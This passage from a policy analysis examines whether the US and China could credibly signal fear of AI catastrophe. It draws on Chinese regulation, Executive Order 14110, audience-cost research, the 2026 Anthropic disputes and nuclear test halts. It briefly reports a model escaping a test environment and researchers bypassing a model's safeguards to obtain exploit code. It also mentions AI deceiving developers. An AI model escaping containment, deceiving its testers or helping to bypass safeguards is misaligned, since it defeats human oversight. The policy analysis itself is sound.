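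These controls bear on whether a government that feared AI catastrophe would act on that fear. An American president who wanted to stop a release would have to contend with Congress, the courts and the companies' lobbyists. Chinese regulators, by contrast, stopped a $37 billion share sale almost overnight. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, told The Guardian that this kind of central authority might help China respond to an AI disaster, according to The News International. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautioned that neither government looked ready for a real loss of control.

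The crackdown, however, makes it harder for Beijing to show that it fears AI catastrophe by restraining an AI company. Beijing said it was acting against monopoly, financial risk, threats to data security and harm to children, and many observers thought the Party also wanted to rein in very rich businessmen. The government could restrain an AI company for any of these reasons. If the CAC kept a new DeepSeek model off the market, Washington would first wonder how the company had displeased the Party.

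The crackdown also did not last. As the economy weakened, officials eased off and began to court the same companies again. In February 2025, Xi met Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, at a gathering of private business leaders. A rival that slowed down in response to Chinese restraint would have to consider how quickly Beijing could reverse its policy, with no independent legislature or judiciary to stop it.

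### Could censorship explain the rules?

The registration system is what one would expect if it existed to protect political control. The register of algorithms predates ChatGPT and first covered the software that chooses which videos and news people see. TC260's 2024 testing document lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state. Most of the rest concern discrimination, unfair business practices and harm to people's rights, and none of the 31 involves a model escaping human control.

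The exemption for research also suggests that the controls are meant for censorship, since a censor has no reason to worry about a model that only a company's own engineers can use. A government that feared losing control of AI would worry a great deal about such a model, because an AI system could deceive its developers or copy itself elsewhere long before the public had access to it.

A government with no fear of catastrophe would therefore almost certainly have created much the same system. Suppose there was a 95% chance that such a government would create it, and a 99% chance that a fearful one would. A rival that initially saw a 30% chance that Beijing was fearful would raise that estimate only to about 31% after seeing the system. These numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar result.

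Political control and fear of AI may be compatible. An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's, and a leadership that dislikes any independent power might take that danger more seriously than a liberal government would. Wang, of the Carnegie Endowment, sees Chinese regulators turning this year from what AI says to what it does. If Beijing decided to regulate dangerous capabilities, it could use the register, the test staff and the power to withhold approval. This suggests that China could act quickly, but Washington would still need some sign that Beijing wanted to.

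Fear of American AI is another possible motive. On 13 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. A government with that worry would want better defences and better models of its own, and would welcome a slowdown in American AI development.

### What censorship would not explain

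The parts of Chinese policy hardest to explain as censorship are the warnings about models that resist shutdown, deceive evaluators or improve themselves, and the passage in *Qiushi* on human survival, but none of these binds companies. The binding rules are the easiest to explain as censorship. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, is probably right that Beijing has more in common with Americans worried about AI than people assume, but Beijing has so far shown this mainly through non-binding statements.

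The promised AI law could change that. It could require companies to test models for deception and escape before using them internally, or limit how far they could let AI systems develop their successors. Either rule would slow research as well as sales without helping censorship. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, so the second rule would restrict something at least one leading Chinese company badly wants to do.

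Restricting the release of model weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model on their own computers, would also hurt China's AI companies. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their weights, and Zhou credits their success to this strategy and to low prices. TC260 notes that users can strip the safety mechanisms from such models and that developers cannot repair every copy. But a general ban would be ambiguous evidence that Beijing fears a catastrophe. Users can remove political censorship in the same way, and Beijing might also want to stop American companies from studying Chinese work.

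A ban on one model for one stated reason would be much clearer evidence of fear. In August 2026, after Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights, the model got around the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. Suppose Beijing refused to let Moonshot release the next version until it had passed a test for this behaviour. A fearful government might do this with probability 0.3, say, and an ambitious one with probability 0.03. A rival that initially saw a 0.3 probability that Beijing was fearful would raise it to about 0.81 after seeing such a refusal, but would lower it only to about 0.24 after seeing none. Beijing would have to announce and explain the decision, however, because the CAC publishes lists of the services it has registered but not of those it has turned down.

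## Pledges and the political price of breaking them in Washington and Beijing

On 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, President Donald Trump cancelled the main American policy on the dangers of frontier AI. President Joe Biden had introduced it 448 days earlier by executive order, which a president can issue or withdraw alone. A pledge of restraint can reassure a rival only if breaking it would hurt the government that made it, so it matters whether anyone faced political consequences for this reversal.

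### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order covered "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. According to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model might help non-experts make biological weapons, automate powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act.

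Developers had to tell the government what models they were training or planned to train, who held the finished models' weights, and how the weights were protected from theft. They also had to report the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. These included tests of whether a model could copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The government imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence.

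Biden's order required developers to share their test results before releasing a model, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) noted, but they did not have to wait for permission. It therefore gave them paperwork and took away some secrecy, but delayed them very little. A government driven by ambition rather than fear would also want to know what its companies are building. It would have even more reason to want the order's instruction that the Commerce Department make American cloud companies report foreigners who used their computers to train large models. *Costly signaling* (Daniels, 2023) discussed the order as a case for clear signals in AI policy. The order was a fairly clear signal, since it named loss of control as a danger, but it required little sacrifice.

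Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI along with 77 other orders and memoranda, by the White House's count. His stated reasons concerned diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, not AI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Pushes to Make US an AI Superpower, With Fewer Guardrails* (2025), the revocation immediately halted important safety and transparency requirements. Trump also directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's policy, in a further order that the Federal Register (2025) published three days after the first.

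There is little sign that Trump suffered politically for cancelling Biden's executive order on AI. He had promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel it "on Day One", as The Washington Times (2024) reported, and the 2024 Republican platform repeated the promise, so keeping the order would have broken his word. AI was also not yet a top concern for American voters, according to Fortune (2024). Some of the order's supporters thought that much of its value would survive. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that agencies had already written the reports it called for. But supporters who had valued the order for its continuing duties on developers still lost those duties.

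### When the sender changes

In signalling models, a government usually has a fixed *type*, such as fearful or ambitious, which its rival tries to discover. Patell and Guest describe the *type shift problem*, in which a government's type may change because new people take power or the same people change their aims. A rival may also expect leaders to become more aggressive as overwhelming power comes within reach.

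Their model concerns a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and has promised not to use it to threaten its rival's survival. This is a different kind of restraint from slowing AI development, but similar reasoning applies. The rival can attack first, at a cost of c, or trust the promise and risk a larger loss, V, if the other state exploits its advantage. If a restrained government has a probability p of turning aggressive in the meantime, trusting it costs the rival pV on average. The rival will therefore trust it only if

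p ≤ c / V.

If exploitation would be ten times as bad as war, the rival can tolerate at most a one in ten chance that the government will change.

This result depends on the new government escaping the penalty for breaking the promise. In the same model, a promise holds only if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exploiting the advantage, and a penalty of that size would deter a newly aggressive government too. Biden's order shows how a successor can escape the penalty, because Trump had never promised to keep the order and so nobody could accuse him of breaking his word. In the earlier example, a penalty above 20 would make even an ambitious state honour its pledge to give up a fifth of its lead, but a president who had campaigned against the pledge might face no penalty, or even win votes by dropping it.

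The same problem could stop China from slowing in response to American restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China gains 10 from slowing if the American restraint lasts and loses 30 if Washington resumes the race. China should slow only if the chance of resumption is 25% or less. The White House changed parties at six of the nine presidential elections from 1992 to 2024. If a new party would drop the policy half the time, the chance of a reversal at the next election is about 33%, so China would not slow even if it were certain that the current president was sincere.

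A government can also shift towards caution. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine advanced models for 30 days before they give other trusted partners access. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in the earlier order he revoked, although the emphasis has moved from making AI safe to protecting against cyberattacks. Beijing may welcome the change, but US policy has reversed twice in three years, so Beijing has little basis for predicting what it will be three years from now.

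### Democracies and one-party states

Audience costs, the penalties a leader suffers at home for backing down, could still make that leader's own promises more reliable, even if they don't bind the next leader. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a public contest in which each side can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. These penalties grow as the contest goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down, so its rival learns more from its decision to escalate. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly than authoritarian states.

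The political scientist Jessica Weeks replied that an audience need not consist of voters. Officials in some authoritarian states can also remove a leader if they can coordinate without being caught. Weeks's example is the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964. The plotters first secured the support of the secret police, which Khrushchev did not control, and most of them kept their jobs afterwards. The threat of removal makes a leader's words more credible only if foreigners can see that it exists.

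To test this, Weeks compared military disputes between 1946 and 1999, looking at how often the target of a threat or attack responded with military action of its own. A low rate suggests that targets took the challenger seriously. These estimates allow for differences in power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute:

| Government that made the challenge | Chance that the target resisted |
|---|---|
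| Stable democracy | about 27% |
| Single-party state | about 27% |
| Military government | about 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

In a *personalist* dictatorship, the leader controls the security services and decides who gets high office, so colleagues have neither the means nor much reason to rebel. The differences in the table are only suggestive, since personalist dictatorships were the one category that differed from stable democracies at the usual level of statistical confidence. The data can't show directly that fear of punishment at home caused the difference, and they cover threats rather than promises of restraint.

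### Experiments on broken words

Leaders who would suffer serious political damage by backing down try to avoid crises in which they might have to, so real audience costs are hard to observe and researchers often use surveys instead. In the best-known experiment, Michael Tomz asked about 1,100 American adults to imagine that one country had invaded another. Some read that the president had stayed out, and others that the president had threatened to use force and then stayed out. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher after the empty threat.

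A government that broke an AI pledge would be doing what it had promised not to do, which is almost the reverse of failing to carry out a threat. Experiments on presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it are closer to the AI case. In one, Americans disapproved more of a president who had broken such a promise than of one who had made none, and Quek found a similar penalty in a separate experiment. But the penalty did not appear when other researchers repeated the first experiment, so it may depend on the time and the circumstances. Yoder also points out that voters seem less willing to punish a broken assurance than a broken threat. For both reasons, Tomz's 16 points are a poor guide to what a president would lose by resuming an AI race.

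Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, studied the penalty abroad instead. Takei surveyed Americans about China and Japan breaking assurances of peace, which is closer to AI restraint than Tomz's empty threat. Patell and Guest cite the study as evidence that fear of damage to a government's reputation abroad can make its assurances credible. But the survey measured the views of the American public, while the Chinese leadership would care more about how officials in Washington and other capitals reacted. A poor reputation also matters less to a government that expects to need fewer partners.

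The Chinese public can also disapprove when its government fails to carry out a threat. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But vague tough talk raised approval even when no action followed, and so did explaining that restraint now would bring success later. Since the government can explain inaction in ways the public accepts, it could probably justify both starting and ending an AI slowdown.

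A real penalty reassures a rival only if the rival knows about it. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that most experiments question citizens of the country making the threat, but the signal has to convince people in the country receiving it. An official in Beijing may know that American voters can remove a president and still doubt that they would do so for breaking a promise to China.

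### Few such costs in real crises

Researchers have found hardly any audience costs in real crises since 1945. Leaders seldom make threats that leave them no way out. Voters care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said, and they care about their country's honour whether or not anyone made a threat. Authoritarian governments often don't interpret threats from democracies the way the theory assumes.

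Because voters focus on policy, a president who resumed an AI race would anger people who wanted AI to slow down, even without having promised anything. A pledge adds only the anger at the broken promise, which may be small. That small addition hardly matters to a rival that mainly wants the restraint to last, since anger at the policy deters a president just as well.

Reiter goes further and argues that governments avoid tying their hands at all. On this account, the United States preferred Cold War commitments that it could escape, because a binding one might have dragged it into a war it did not want to fight. A binding AI pause carries a similar danger, because a government will want to be free to resume if a rival cheats or a new safety method makes the pause unnecessary.

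If Reiter is right, a rival can infer little from a flexible pledge, because a fearful government might be almost as likely as an ambitious one to include an escape clause. For example, the probabilities might be 0.8 for a fearful government and 0.95 for an ambitious one. A rival that initially saw a 0.3 chance that the government was fearful would then lower its estimate only to about 0.27 after seeing an escape clause, but would raise it to about 0.63 after seeing a pledge without one.

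Patell and Guest warn that the value of a decisive lead could far outweigh most penalties. They also doubt that Americans would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other countries could do little to a state that no longer needed them, although it would still lose the goodwill that a prosperous and trusted power enjoys. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) makes the related point that a country in a dispute with another may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. By the same logic, a president might accept a very large penalty in exchange for a lead in AI that looked permanent.

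### Would American voters punish a president?

American opinion on AI has changed a lot since 2024. In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC reported, in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Voters now seem much more likely to punish a return to racing than they were when they elected Trump after he had promised to cancel Biden's order.

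Even a small number of voters could matter. Suppose that the 64% figure for adults also holds for voters, that half of that 64% supported the president's party, and that one in twenty of those supporters switched to the other party because the president had resumed the race. The president's party would lose 1.6% of all voters, and the margin between the parties would move by 3.2 percentage points because each lost vote would go to the other side. Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by about 1.5 points. But the half and the one in twenty are invented, and a poll on the pace of AI can't show how many Americans would change their vote over it.

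Voters who say AI is moving too fast also don't necessarily want the United States to slow down while China carries on. A president who resumed the race would almost certainly accuse Beijing of cheating, and most voters couldn't check whether that was true. They might not know the race had resumed if companies used their new models only for internal research. A second-term president cannot run again, so voters would have to punish the party's next candidate instead.

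Voters are therefore most likely to deter a president from resuming the race openly and without provocation shortly before an election. Beijing would have more reason to worry that a president would resume it secretly or could blame China for the decision. Regular public reports on what the leading companies were training, like the private ones the government received under Biden's order, would make voters a more effective check, and Beijing could read the reports too.

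### Who could punish a broken pledge in Beijing?

China would have looked fairly promising under Weeks's theory two decades ago. Its top leaders governed more collectively, and Hu Jintao handed over the Communist Party leadership after two five-year terms. Xi Jinping has since concentrated power. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and Xi filled the Party's highest committee with allies when he began a third term as Party leader in 2022. In October 2025 the Party announced that it had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of two vice-chairmen of the commission that commands the armed forces.

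By Weeks's tests, China under Xi looks much closer to a personalist dictatorship than to the Soviet Union that removed Khrushchev. Members of the Party's Central Committee could in principle punish Xi for breaking an AI pledge, but they would have to coordinate while being watched by security services that answer to him, and many owe him their positions. They would also need a reason to punish him, and most would probably be pleased if breaking the pledge put China ahead in AI.

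Chinese nationalism would also make an AI pledge to Washington harder to trust. Beijing allowed large anti-American protests in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but prevented them in 2001, after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter. Weiss has argued that allowing such protests can be a credible signal that Beijing will stand firm, because the government risks the crowd turning on it. An AI pledge doesn't gain credibility in this way, because angry nationalists would be more likely to punish Xi for making it than for breaking it.

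A pledge to the Chinese public might be a little harder to break. If the Party told citizens it was holding back dangerous AI to protect them and then changed course, people harmed by a later accident could blame it. But the most recent comparable case is discouraging. At the Party congress in October 2022, Xi defended the strict "zero-Covid" controls, which had imposed large economic costs in the name of public safety. About seven weeks later, after protests in several cities, the government dropped most of them. Public anger had helped to end the controls, and neither Xi nor anyone else at the top visibly lost power over the reversal.

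Washington would also struggle to see any punishment coming. In Khrushchev's last years, Western newspapers regularly reported on his rivals and his weakening position. Outsiders today have little reliable information about disagreements among China's leaders, and a purge could mean either that Xi is secure or that he is worried. Even a real threat of punishment can't reassure American officials if they can't tell whether anyone could carry it out.

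China has one advantage over the United States in making long-term pledges. It has had three Party leaders since 1989, compared with six American presidents. A pledge by Xi might well outlast two or three American administrations. But it would depend mainly on his continued support, since no one else could be relied on to enforce it.

### Orders, statutes and Party decisions

Since political penalties are so uncertain, a rival may do better to ask how much work it would take to undo a commitment.

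| Form of commitment | Who can undo it | Likely time needed | What a rival could see beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order | The president alone | A day | Campaign promises |
| American agency regulation | The agency, subject to the courts | Often a year or more | Published proposals and public comments |
| American federal statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | Months or years | Bills, debates and votes |
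| Chinese Party decision | The top leadership | Days or weeks | Often nothing |
| Chinese national law | The legislature, which follows the Party | Months, or less if urgent | Usually a published draft |

Trump needed only a signature to undo Biden's order, and he reported the change to the speaker of the House in a letter eight weeks later, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent regulation in September 2024 that would have made developers report on their most advanced models, but it never finalised the rule. If it had, the new administration would have had to go through a formal process to repeal it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, complained that the White House should not have tried to make AI law "by executive decree", according to R Street Institute's *GOP platform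 distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. A rival that wanted American restraint to last could make the same complaint.

A statute would reduce the type shift problem without solving it. In the earlier example, a new party in the White House dropped an order half the time, giving a 33% chance of reversal at the next election. If it could repeal a statute only a tenth of the time, the chance would fall to about 7%, well below the 25% China could tolerate. Patell and Guest also expect a president to suffer more politically for ignoring a law, because that would mean defying Congress as well as breaking a promise. Their example is a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force.

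Presidents can also decline to enforce a law. Congress voted in 2024 to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. Three days later, the same day he revoked Biden's AI order, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the ban for 75 days, and he extended the delay several times. An AI statute that left enforcement entirely to the president could fail the same way. A statute would be harder to set aside if states, courts or private citizens could also enforce it, or if companies had to stop work until an independent body gave permission.

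A Party decision can last far longer than an American order. The one-child policy, set out in 1980, survived for 35 years and several changes of leader, although many families deeply disliked it. But it lasted because successive leaders kept choosing it, and zero-Covid ended within weeks once the leadership changed its mind. A Chinese AI law would make the commitment more public and give officials across the country clearer instructions, but it would not give anyone the power to hold the leadership to it. Beijing's more promising option would be a commitment that takes time to reverse physically, such as letting foreign inspectors monitor its data centres or handing advanced chips to a third country, because Washington could then see the reversal beginning and respond.

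## Washington's two actions against Anthropic in 2026

The Trump administration seriously harmed Anthropic twice in 2026, without a new law or a pledge. In February it cut the company off from military business because Anthropic would not drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models three days after releasing them. A government can harm a leading AI company, by taking away its customers or damaging its reputation, without restraining it, which would mean limiting what the company may build or what anyone may do with its models. Beijing might still see both actions as sacrifices that an ambitious government would avoid, since the American lead in AI depends partly on Anthropic.

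### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. The terms for military users always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" instead, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet wage war reliably on its own, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do.

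On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would either use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits or designate it a *supply-chain risk*, a legal label for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on them. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

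### Two courts disagree

Hegseth relied on two laws for the designation, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether officials who professed a fear had behaved as if they felt it, which is much the same problem a rival government faces. On 27 August she ruled that they had not. Days before calling Anthropic a danger to national security, Hegseth had threatened to force it to keep supplying the military. The day after he signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. By April, officials were discussing with Anthropic how to use Mythos. Lin found none of this consistent with "a genuine fear" that the company would sabotage its software, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism.

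On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

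On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

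The two judgments differ on whether the Pentagon sincerely distrusted Anthropic, but neither contains evidence that the Pentagon feared AI. Even on the majority's account, the Pentagon worried that Claude would refuse to do something, not that it would escape control. The government also conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. If the Pentagon had feared such models, it would have had the same reason to exclude Anthropic's competitors.

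### Punishment for self-imposed limits

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers asked it what the measures meant for them. But in March Lin suspended the measures before her, and the company's revenue kept growing. Its main Pentagon agreement had been worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than one day's revenue in the third quarter.

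The United States lost less than Anthropic did. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, so some of the work moved from one leading American company to another. An ambitious government can accept that, because the country's lead stays about the same size.

The Pentagon was also asking for fewer limits on AI. A government that feared losing control of AI would have reason to welcome a supplier that refused to let its model kill people without human supervision. The designation's supporters reply that the dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a technology on which missions depend. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but would not give any company a veto. A fearful government could accept these arguments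 and still write the two limits into its own rules. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 instead required every Pentagon contract for AI services to allow "any lawful use", in a passage that rejected "utopian idealism".

Suppose a fearful government would punish a company for such limits with probability 0.05 and an ambitious one with probability 0.15. A rival that initially saw a 0.3 chance that Washington was fearful would lower its estimate to about 0.13 after the designation. These numbers are invented, but with any numbers, the designation could raise the rival's estimate only if a fearful government were more likely than an ambitious one to punish a company for its caution.

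Anthropic sent a much clearer signal than the government did, since it risked billions of dollars to keep two limits. But this is evidence of the company's beliefs rather than the government's, and it is mixed. Before the dispute, Weijin Research, a Chinese analysis firm, had argued that Anthropic's reputation for safety also protected it from commercial competition.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

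Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that the United States had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI models, but never to a model.

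The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It applied inside the country because export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export". The order did not bar Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

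The government's letter cited national security without giving details. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* is more sympathetic to the government. Anthropic had itself judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release, so Fable 5, the public version, might be dangerous too if people could easily bypass its safeguards.

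On 26 June the department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help test them, and computing power for its research.

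Anthropic has not said how much revenue it lost. At its third-quarter rate of $185 million a day, which is probably more than it was earning in June, it would earn about $3.3 billion in 18 days. Its older models stayed on sale, so it lost only part of that. If it lost a tenth, the order cost it $330 million, equal to 330 maximum fines under California's SB 53.

Even a complete halt to American AI research for the 18 days the order lasted would have given up only about a tenth of a six-month lead. That is less than the 15% that the ambitious state in the worked example would sacrifice, so it would not have proved that the government feared an AI catastrophe. The order gave up much less than a halt would have, because other American companies could carry on as before and Anthropic's American researchers could still use the models. The loss of foreign researchers' access could have mattered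 more if it had lasted, since Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading American companies are foreign-born, though some of these will be citizens.

### A danger, or a technology to keep from rivals?

The June order is better evidence of fear than the Pentagon's designation, because it responded to a danger that could strike the United States. A hacker using Fable 5 without safeguards could attack American banks and hospitals as well as foreign ones. The government acted within three days of the release, against a company worth $965 billion and a product with a vast number of users. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the government later extended the restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which makes a private quarrel with Anthropic a less complete explanation for the order.

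But the order also fits a policy of keeping powerful technology from rivals. An American criminal could have used Amazon's technique as easily as a foreign one, yet the order did not restrict Americans. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was the first model to return, and it went to American organisations. When the government eased the order, a Commerce Department spokesman said officials had worked "to ensure America remains the global leader in AI" (Fortune, 2026). Around the same time, the Center for AI Safety noted a Financial Times report that the NSA was using Mythos for cyberattacks.

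The lack of a federal statute for stopping model releases partly explains this. Officials who wanted to act that evening may have used the most readily available tool, which happened to apply to foreigners. They may even have expected Anthropic to shut the models off for everyone. However, the president does not need a statute to tell the NSA to stop using a model.

Hostility towards Anthropic is another possible motive for the order, which The Atlantic described as part of a White House "war" against the company (excerpted in Willison, 2026). Others blamed Anthropic's frequent warnings about AI. According to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), five in every thousand words the company published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, about eight times OpenAI's rate. If companies conclude that warnings lead to bans, they may publish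 fewer warnings, and governments on both sides would then know less about the dangers.

Because the June order has so many possible explanations, it should not change a rival's mind much. If a fearful government would have issued it with probability 0.5 and an ambitious one with probability 0.4, a rival's belief that the government is fearful would rise from 0.3 to only about 0.35. The order should be more informative to a rival that doubts whether Washington can act on its fears. Officials took a leading model off the market in one evening, without waiting for Congress, although they also put it back in less than three weeks.

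### How Chinese commentators saw it

Chinese commentators mostly saw the Pentagon dispute as a power struggle between Washington and Silicon Valley. Many were amused, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Anthropic had lobbied for chip restrictions on China and had just accused three Chinese companies of copying its models. Washington had now given it a label previously reserved for companies like Huawei. The business site TMTPost wrote that idealists who tried to balance commerce and ethics would end up "under the wheels of power". Many Chinese observers thought their own country had settled the matter long ago, since nobody there expected a company to set limits on military use.

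Yao and Li (2026), at Fudan University in Shanghai, likewise presented the dispute as a contest over who defines the guardrails in *Anthropic and the Trump Administration in Direct Confrontation*. A column on the nationalist site Guancha did discuss fear of AI, but attributed it to Amodei, arguing that he regards very capable AI as dangerous in anyone's hands and so draws red lines against the Pentagon as well as China. ChinaTalk itself concludes that, for Chinese audiences, the episode made American talk of democratic AI governance look more like a bid for advantage than a principle. These are the views of journalists and scholars, and the Chinese leadership may see the dispute differently.

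Within days of the June order, Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run, whatever its nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser think the company meant this as an answer to the order. If so, Zhipu treated the order as a reason for customers to distrust American suppliers, and saw no need to hold back its own model. One company's marketing is weak evidence of what Beijing concluded. But an official who shared the state security minister's worry about Mythos would find little reassurance in an order that let Americans keep using the model.

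### An order prompted by fear of the model

The government would have written a different order if it had feared Fable 5 itself as well as the people who might misuse it.

| | The June order | An order prompted by fear of the model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it bars | Foreign nationals | Everyone, including American users, Anthropic's researchers and federal agencies |
| Which models it covers | Two from Anthropic, and later one from OpenAI | Every model of similar ability, whoever built it |
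| What danger it answers | People getting around the safeguards | The model escaping, deceiving its testers or helping to build its successor |
| What brings it to an end | Better safeguards and promises to the government | Passing a published test for the dangerous behaviour |

Barring federal agencies from using Mythos would be the most informative part of the order. The NSA would lose a way to break into Chinese networks, which an ambitious government would be very reluctant to accept. If a fearful government would issue such an order with probability 0.25 and an ambitious one with probability 0.02, a rival's belief that the government fears AI catastrophe would rise from 0.3 to about 0.84.

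Beijing would have trouble confirming that the agencies had obeyed. The evidence in the California case showed that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot shut it down or see what users ask it, so even the company could not confirm that the government had complied. By contrast, anyone can check whether the public has access to a model. In June the public lost access everywhere, much as it would have under the stricter order, but only because Anthropic could not tell its American users from the rest.

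## Halting weapons tests and withdrawing weapons alone, 1958 to 2022

Several times since 1958, nuclear powers have stopped testing weapons or taken them out of service before a rival agreed to do the same. Such *unilateral restraint* has a much longer record for weapons than for AI, and the archives for some cases are now open. In most cases, the government stopped when it had little to lose by doing so, and its rival noticed this.

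### The test halt of 1958 to 1961

On 31 March 1958, days after finishing its largest series of nuclear tests so far, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the other nuclear powers to follow. The United States kept testing that summer, while experts from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network for detecting tests was feasible. In August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to stop for a year once treaty talks began, which they did on 31 October. A week later Eisenhower complained in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet Union was still testing. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and neither country tested for almost three years.

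Both governments had just completed a series of tests, so they gave up little at first. They gave up more as their laboratories developed designs they could not test. The Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament* records that in early 1958, before the halt, an American working group studied what each side would lose technically by stopping and how well the United States could monitor a halt. Large explosions in the atmosphere scatter radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, but small underground ones are much easier to hide. Nobody built the monitoring network the experts had discussed, so each side had to take the other's underground restraint partly on trust.

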